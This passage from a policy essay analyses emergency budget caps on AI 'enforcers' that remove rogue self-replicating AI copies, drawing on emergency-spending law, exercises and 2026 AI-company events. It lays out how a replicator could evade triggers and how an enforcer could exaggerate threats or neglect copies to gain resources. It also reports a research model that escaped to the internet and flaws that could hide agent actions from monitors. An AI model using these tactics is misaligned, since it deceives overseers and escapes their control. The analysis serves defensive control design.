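- It covers only clothing, food, forage, fuel, quarters, transportation, and medical and hospital supplies.
- Purchases can't exceed the needs of the current year.
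- The defence secretary must tell Congress immediately when using it.
- He or she must then report the estimated commitments every quarter.

The military has used the exception repeatedly. The largest use, about $7.4 billion in 2008 prices, was in 1968, when supplemental funding for the Vietnam War came late. According to the Congressional Research Service, the military also invoked the act after the 2001 attacks but spent nothing under it. The department reads the act as permitting commitments but not payments, so suppliers have to wait until Congress provides the money. This gives Congress some control even after the department has acted.

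The same history shows that even a closed list can be read broadly, since the department's power to buy "transportation" came to cover operating aircraft on bombing missions in Southeast Asia. In the 1970s, one senator tried to repeal the act because he thought it eroded Congress's authority over spending. A surge rule should therefore also list what an enforcer can never receive, such as permission to copy itself outside its assigned data centres or to change the trigger for its own surge. Immediate notice would work well for AI enforcers too, but quarterly reports would be too slow, because a lineage that doubles every week doubles 13 times in a quarter.

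Auditors can check afterwards whether an emergency was real. GAO's *U.S. Department of Agriculture—Operations of the Farm Service Agency* (2020), a decision by Congress's audit office, examined what one agency did when its funding lapsed. The auditors accepted spending that prevented an imminent threat to the government's financial interests in property, but found that the department broke the law with other spending. Auditors could likewise separate the justified uses of an enforcer's emergency budget from the unjustified ones. They would need the enforcer's records, which someone other than the enforcer would have to store.

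"Emergency" also needs a strict definition. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours lower government spending, estimates that Congress has designated $9.6 trillion as emergency spending since 1991, which exempted it from the usual budget controls. Much of that paid for real crises, but the exemption gives people a reason to call ordinary spending an emergency. A trigger defined as a number of rogue AI copies would be harder to interpret loosely.

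### A lineage that stays below the trigger

A replicator that knew the trigger could try to stay under it. If the trigger were 600 copies, a lineage could grow to 500 and then slow down, and enforcers limited to 40 removals a day could not clear it once it sped up again. This tactic fails if the trigger is no higher than the base escape threshold, which is 404 copies in the example, because enforcers can clear any lineage that stays below that size without a surge.

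The lineage could also split into groups that appear unrelated. If it split into three groups of 200 copies, each would look harmless by itself, but together they would gain about 59 copies a day, and the same enforcers would have to remove them all. The trigger should therefore count every replicator the enforcers are responsible for.

A count of rogue copies will be too low if some are hidden. Ecologists estimate animal populations by capturing and marking some animals, then checking how many of the animals in a second sample are marked. Two independent search teams could do something similar. If one finds 120 copies and the other finds 100, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimate is 120 × 100/30, or 400 copies. This method underestimates the total if some copies are hard for both teams to find, so the threshold for raising the budget needs to be set lower to allow for the error. Unexplained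 use of compute could be another warning sign.

### False alarms

An alarm that wrongly signals an outbreak on 1% of days would raise the budget needlessly three or four times a year, probably far more often than real outbreaks occur. If the rule required two such alarms on the same day, and their errors were independent, this would happen only about once in 27 years. But two alarms that run on the same AI model could easily make the same mistake, and waiting for both could delay the response to a real outbreak.

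A replicator might also cause false alarms by sacrificing a few hundred easily found copies, so that the enforcers use up their surge before the real expansion. Humans could hold part of the surge in reserve and limit the number of automatic releases per quarter. Any release beyond that limit would need their approval, and they could ask why the alarms keep coming.

The rule should also require compensation for mistakes. The 2004 proposal would have given full financial compensation to innocent people detained during an emergency. Compensating the owners of legitimate agents that an enforcer wrongly removes would cost much less, and it would give the enforcer's operators a reason to avoid such errors.

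### An enforcer that exaggerates the threat

If larger outbreaks bring larger budgets, an enforcer that values resources has a reason to overstate the number of copies. It could also let a lineage grow past the size that triggers a budget increase and then report the true number. Even if the enforcer isn't scheming, operators who reward it for total removals might unintentionally train it to leave some copies alive, because a surviving lineage gives it more copies to remove than one that dies out.

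Someone other than the enforcer should therefore do the counting. In the exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe, governments had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks, so they could not assess the danger with confidence, and officials wanted independent technical capacity. A government that relied on an enforcer's account of an outbreak would have the same problem.

An independent count exposes exaggeration but not deliberate neglect, which testers could detect by planting harmless decoys that resemble replicator copies. If an enforcer usually finds 90 of 100 decoys but finds only 40 in the weeks before it requests a surge, somebody should investigate before approving the request. A capable enforcer might learn to recognise decoys, so testers would have to keep changing them.

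Humans could also give the extra resources to a different enforcer, run by a different organisation, so that the enforcer that let the lineage grow would gain nothing. This works less well if both enforcers run on the same model, since each might let a lineage grow to get the other more resources, expecting the other to do the same in return.

### When is it over?

Gruetzemacher insists that humans eliminate the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise they return to where they started. But the dormant copies he warns about could restart once containment is relaxed. For example, a small program could monitor the news and restart the AI when reports suggest that people are becoming less vigilant. Nobody could then prove that the last copy was gone, so if lowering the emergency budget required that proof, the budget would never be lowered.

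A surge can end before every copy is gone, however. In the example, enforcers with their base cap can contain up to 404 copies that wake at once, if they start removing them immediately. If they need 14 days to notice, the lineage has time to double twice, so they can contain only about 100. Whoever ends the surge must then judge whether more than 100 dormant copies are likely to remain, which searchers can at least estimate. Faster detection would let them end it sooner.

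Officials could also lower the cap in steps, watching closely for a few weeks after each one and keeping the automatic part of the surge ready. If dormant copies respond to news, officials could announce that the surge has ended while the cap is still high, and see which copies become active. This might work only once, and it would require officials to mislead the public as well as the replicator.

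Gruetzemacher suggests that machines returning to service after an outbreak could start in a "safe mode" for checks. The only sure method he offers is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely or replace the affected hardware, and he doubts that anyone would choose either unless the damage had been close to existential.

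## Do containment failures push people to lift the caps?

After a containment failure, people will probably raise the enforcer's cap if they think the enforcer lost for lack of resources, and lower it if they think the enforcer did the damage itself. Apparently nobody has used a capped enforcer against real replicators, so the evidence comes from governments in past emergencies, role-playing exercises, and AI companies that changed their own limits in 2026.

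### How a cap might erode

A cap seems harmless before an outbreak, because nobody can point to a copy that a larger budget would have removed. After an outbreak, people can point to stolen savings or broken hospital systems, while an enforcer that escapes human control is still hypothetical. The outbreak makes the cap look more harmful, even though the reasons for having it haven't changed.

After a containment failure, people have to decide how much more enforcement they need, and most of what they know about the threat comes from the enforcers. Even an enforcer that didn't exaggerate would mostly have records of removals, which would tend to make any outbreak look like the result of too few removals.

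Countries may also feel pressure to lift their caps if a rival does so first. If one country lifts its cap and clears its networks, the surviving copies will do best in countries that kept their caps, which gives those countries a reason to lift them too. An uncapped enforcer could be used as a cyberweapon, so other governments might want one. This pressure has limits, since every copy that one country removes can no longer spread to its neighbours, and some governments might prefer to keep their caps and let others remove the copies.

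Finally, officials may keep the larger budget in case dormant copies remain, and the next emergency then starts from there.

The cap can grow a lot even if officials reverse most of each emergency increase. Suppose each emergency triples the cap, and officials later take back two thirds of the increase. A cap of 100 removals a day rises to 300 and then settles at about 167. After five emergencies, it settles at nearly 1,300. If each emergency instead adds a fixed 200 removals, and officials again take back two thirds, the cap is only about 433 after five. The cap's growth therefore depends heavily on whether officials calculate each increase from the original cap or the current one.

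### Would a larger cap have helped?

A failure is a good reason to raise a cap only if a higher cap would have prevented it. Let p be the yearly chance of a disastrous outbreak with the cap, and p′ the chance without it. Let L be the harm from such an outbreak, and D the extra harm per year that people expect from enforcers without a cap. Keeping the cap makes sense as long as

(p − p′)L < D

Suppose people believe p is 2% and p′ is 1%. After a failure, they revise these to 10% and 9%. The danger with the cap is now five times as large, but the benefit of lifting it is unchanged. If they instead revise the figures to 10% and 2%, the benefit is eight times as large.

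It can be hard to tell which revision is right. In the earlier example, 10 copies double every week and enforcers can remove 100 a day. If the enforcers start on day 60, they face about 3,800 copies and must remove more than 377 a day to shrink the population. The company that runs them could truthfully report that they had little more than a quarter of the capacity they needed. An investigator could just as truthfully blame slow detection, because the enforcers would have won with the same cap if they had started two weeks earlier.

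### Government growth after crises

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs, makes the best-known argument that emergency measures outlast emergencies. His publisher, the Independent Institute, says he argued that a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to the growth of American government. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Government Growth* describes the resulting "ratchet effect", in which governments reversed much of their wartime expansion but not all of it, so each crisis left them permanently larger. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

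Higgs didn't think a crisis was enough by itself. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, emphasises the role of ideology in his account, because crises also changed what people thought government was for. Similarly, if the public watched an AI enforcer use emergency powers to end an outbreak, people might come to regard those powers as normal. A successful surge could then weaken support for the cap as much as a failure would.

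The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that crises explain most government growth. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), he argues that most forms of it would probably have happened without war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also well on the way to becoming larger before 1914. Another critic objects that Higgs's account depends on a particular ideological view of law and the economy and neglects rival explanations.

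Cowen's objection matters for enforcers because their budgets might grow even without an outbreak. If companies deploy more AI agents every year, enforcers will have more to check, and their caps could rise steadily. Blaming that growth on past failures would repeat the mistake Cowen sees in the crisis explanation. To show that failures cause caps to rise, researchers would have to compare operators who suffered an outbreak with similar operators who didn't.

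### Emergencies that outlast the danger

Emergency powers are a narrower test than the size of government, because somebody has to declare each emergency and can formally end it. In the 1970s, a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, the oldest from 1933. The Cato Institute now counts 50 active ones, although presidents have had to renew each one yearly since 1976.

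The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations since 1979, with their status up to June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed 47 within the past year, and 34 had ended. The status of the other 10 is unclear, in some cases because nobody formally ended or renewed them. Some emergencies ended only because a new one replaced them. Between 1983 and 2001, presidents declared six emergencies to continue export controls, and the last of these is still in force.

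Congress planned to end emergencies by a vote that the president couldn't veto. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) explains that the Supreme Court ruled out such votes in 1983, so opponents now need a two-thirds majority to override a veto. Congress has effectively ended only one emergency, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. The Cato Institute says each party loses interest in limiting these powers when its own president is in office. A raised cap may similarly stay high for decades if the officials who gain from it can also block its reduction.

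These numbers are weaker evidence that caps erode than they look. Most of the declarations allow sanctions and other economic measures against foreign governments and individuals. Diamond describes the main law behind them as a standard tool of foreign policy, and notes that until recently presidents mostly kept other emergency powers for real crises. The record therefore shows how emergency powers persist, but not that failures caused them to grow.

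Emergencies that followed specific disasters are a closer comparison. The one that suspended a wage law after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 lasted less than two months. The COVID-19 emergency lasted about three years. The emergency that the president declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is still in force and was last renewed in August 2025. Three cases can't establish a rule, but emergencies may last longer when nobody can be sure the threat is over, which is true of terrorism but not of a hurricane. An outbreak that may have left dormant copies is more like terrorism in this respect.

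Congress has also tightened limits on emergency powers after failures. Little, writing for History.com, describes how several abuses came to light at about the same time in the 1970s, including the bombing of Cambodia, the Watergate scandal and COINTELPRO, an FBI programme of covert operations against domestic political groups. Congress re-examined presidential power in response, and in 1976 it ended the four existing emergencies and set rules for new ones. The people who held the powers were at fault in these cases, so a similar failure by an enforcer, such as wrongly deleting a bank's software, might also lead to tighter limits. But the 1976 rules didn't stop the number of emergencies from rising far above four.

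### What players wanted in two exercises

The "Robot Insurgency" exercises tested what people might ask for during an AI outbreak. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each run took two hours and had two stages.

In the first stage, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

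In the second stage of every run, players wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In every run, at least some players argued that defence against AI cyberattacks would probably require AI, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying it quickly. Players also leaned towards more aggressive action when they didn't know whether further attacks were coming. If an enforcer were their main source of information, it might therefore get more resources just by reporting that it couldn't rule out another wave.

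But the players didn't favour unlimited force. In all four runs they questioned whether a wide shutdown was feasible and wanted ways to switch off only the riskiest systems. They also wanted estimates of the harm their emergency measures would do to society. In two runs, they discussed the security and civil rights problems of building shutdown switches into many products. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would destroy equipment needed for the response.

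The exercises support the claim that an outbreak creates demand for stronger tools, including AI. They provide little evidence about caps, because no player controlled a capped enforcer and had to decide whether to lift the cap. Players also bore no consequences for what they recommended. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far, which is as much a reason to prepare earlier as to lift limits later.

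A participant has informally described a different exercise, held in Washington and based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very rapid AI progress. After an AI went conspicuously rogue, the players shut down AI systems internationally, but took a few months to do so properly. By then, a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Most players agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, so they had lost.

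The participant thinks the shutdown also hurt the players by switching off AI systems that might have competed with the rogue one. Someone who accepts this would want powerful enforcers to keep running through the next emergency, but someone else could conclude that the players needed a faster shutdown. The account also raises the question of whether people would have to keep building stronger AI systems indefinitely in case a rogue one was still hiding. If so, surviving copies could keep a cap rising. But this is one person's recollection, and the players lost because they judged that they would, without anyone having modelled the outcome.

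### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies both loosened and tightened their own limits in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This happened months before the summer's incidents, so it is evidence that competition can lead a company to loosen its limits without a containment failure.

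OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with safeguards that block advanced cyber requests, and its plan to loosen them for vetted users came after the Hugging Face attack. The argument for giving trusted defenders stronger tools as attackers improve is similar to the argument for raising an enforcer's cap. But OpenAI may have wanted to loosen the safeguards anyway, since security companies are also customers.

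The companies also became stricter after the incidents. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and Anthropic stopped external cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

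That pause was short. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

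The red-teaming shows that a company can limit some AI systems more tightly while giving others more to do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for models in training, and says the company used its strongest models, with a lot of computing power, to attack the boundaries. Enforcers might get a larger budget in the same way, while everyone involved sees the change as tighter control.

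Anthropic went further on 30 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained AI for research on future models. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

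Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. The summer's failures, which had increased concern about the whole industry, may still have contributed to the delay, but nobody can show how much.

The delay is a partial counterexample to the claim that competition always erodes restraint. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial when leading US companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap were three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of it. Yet Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This is weak evidence that investors reward restraint, since they may have had other reasons to buy that day.

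Amodei also wants a law that would require risk assessments and independent tests and let regulators block training or deployment they judge too dangerous. It would reduce the advantage a rival gains by loosening its limits first. An equivalent rule for enforcers would have to cover every country that has one, which would be much harder to agree on.

Public records could at least show how caps are loosened over time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists safety goals that the company has completed or significantly changed, along with their original wording. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards, which the company finished in October, nearly three months early. If operators published every change to an enforcer's cap alongside the original figure, people could see how far it had risen over several emergencies.

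### Why the companies are an imperfect comparison

People have a much stronger reason to loosen limits on an enforcer than on a model in training, because a cap restricts the system that is supposed to respond to a failure, while a training pause restricts the kind of system that caused it. When OpenAI stopped the agents on its own computers, they could do no more harm, but if officials stopped an enforcer during an outbreak, the replicators would keep multiplying. Anthropic lost time and money in a six-week delay, but a lineage that doubled weekly would grow 64-fold in that time.

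In one respect, caps might last longer than the companies' limits. A company that sets its own limits can change them when competitors catch up, but an enforcer can't raise its own cap if someone else controls the computing power. Whether the cap holds then depends on whoever controls it and how much pressure they face to raise the cap.

### When failure loosens a cap and when it tightens one

| What went wrong | Likely effect on the cap | Closest evidence |
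|---|---|---|
| Enforcers ran out of capacity | rises, and may not fall back fully | demands for AI defence in the exercises that Smith and colleagues ran |
| Enforcers started too late | rises if people blame the budget, stays the same if they blame detection | none |
| Enforcers removed legitimate systems | falls | the 1976 limits on US emergency powers |
| An enforcer became a replicator | falls, unless only other enforcers can stop it | the AI companies' pauses after the 2026 incidents |

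An enforcer that became a replicator would be the hardest case, because the same event would show that enforcers are dangerous and create an urgent need for them. The AI companies escaped this dilemma by switching off computers they owned. If the rogue enforcer had already spread, officials might have to give the remaining enforcers more power just when they had the most reason to distrust them. Officials would be better off if the remaining enforcers ran on a different model, or if they could cut off the rogue's computing power and network access without using AI.

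During an outbreak, people mostly see what the replicators are doing, and the pressure is to loosen the cap. Evidence of an enforcer's own mistakes may come out months later, as investigators examine records and owners complain. If officials set a permanent cap in the first few weeks, they would therefore probably set it too high. They could allow only temporary increases until an investigation is complete.

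Independent investigators could replay the outbreak in a simulation, once with a larger cap and once with an earlier response. If the original cap would have been enough with two more weeks of warning, better monitoring would probably prevent the next failure without giving the enforcers more power to remove things.
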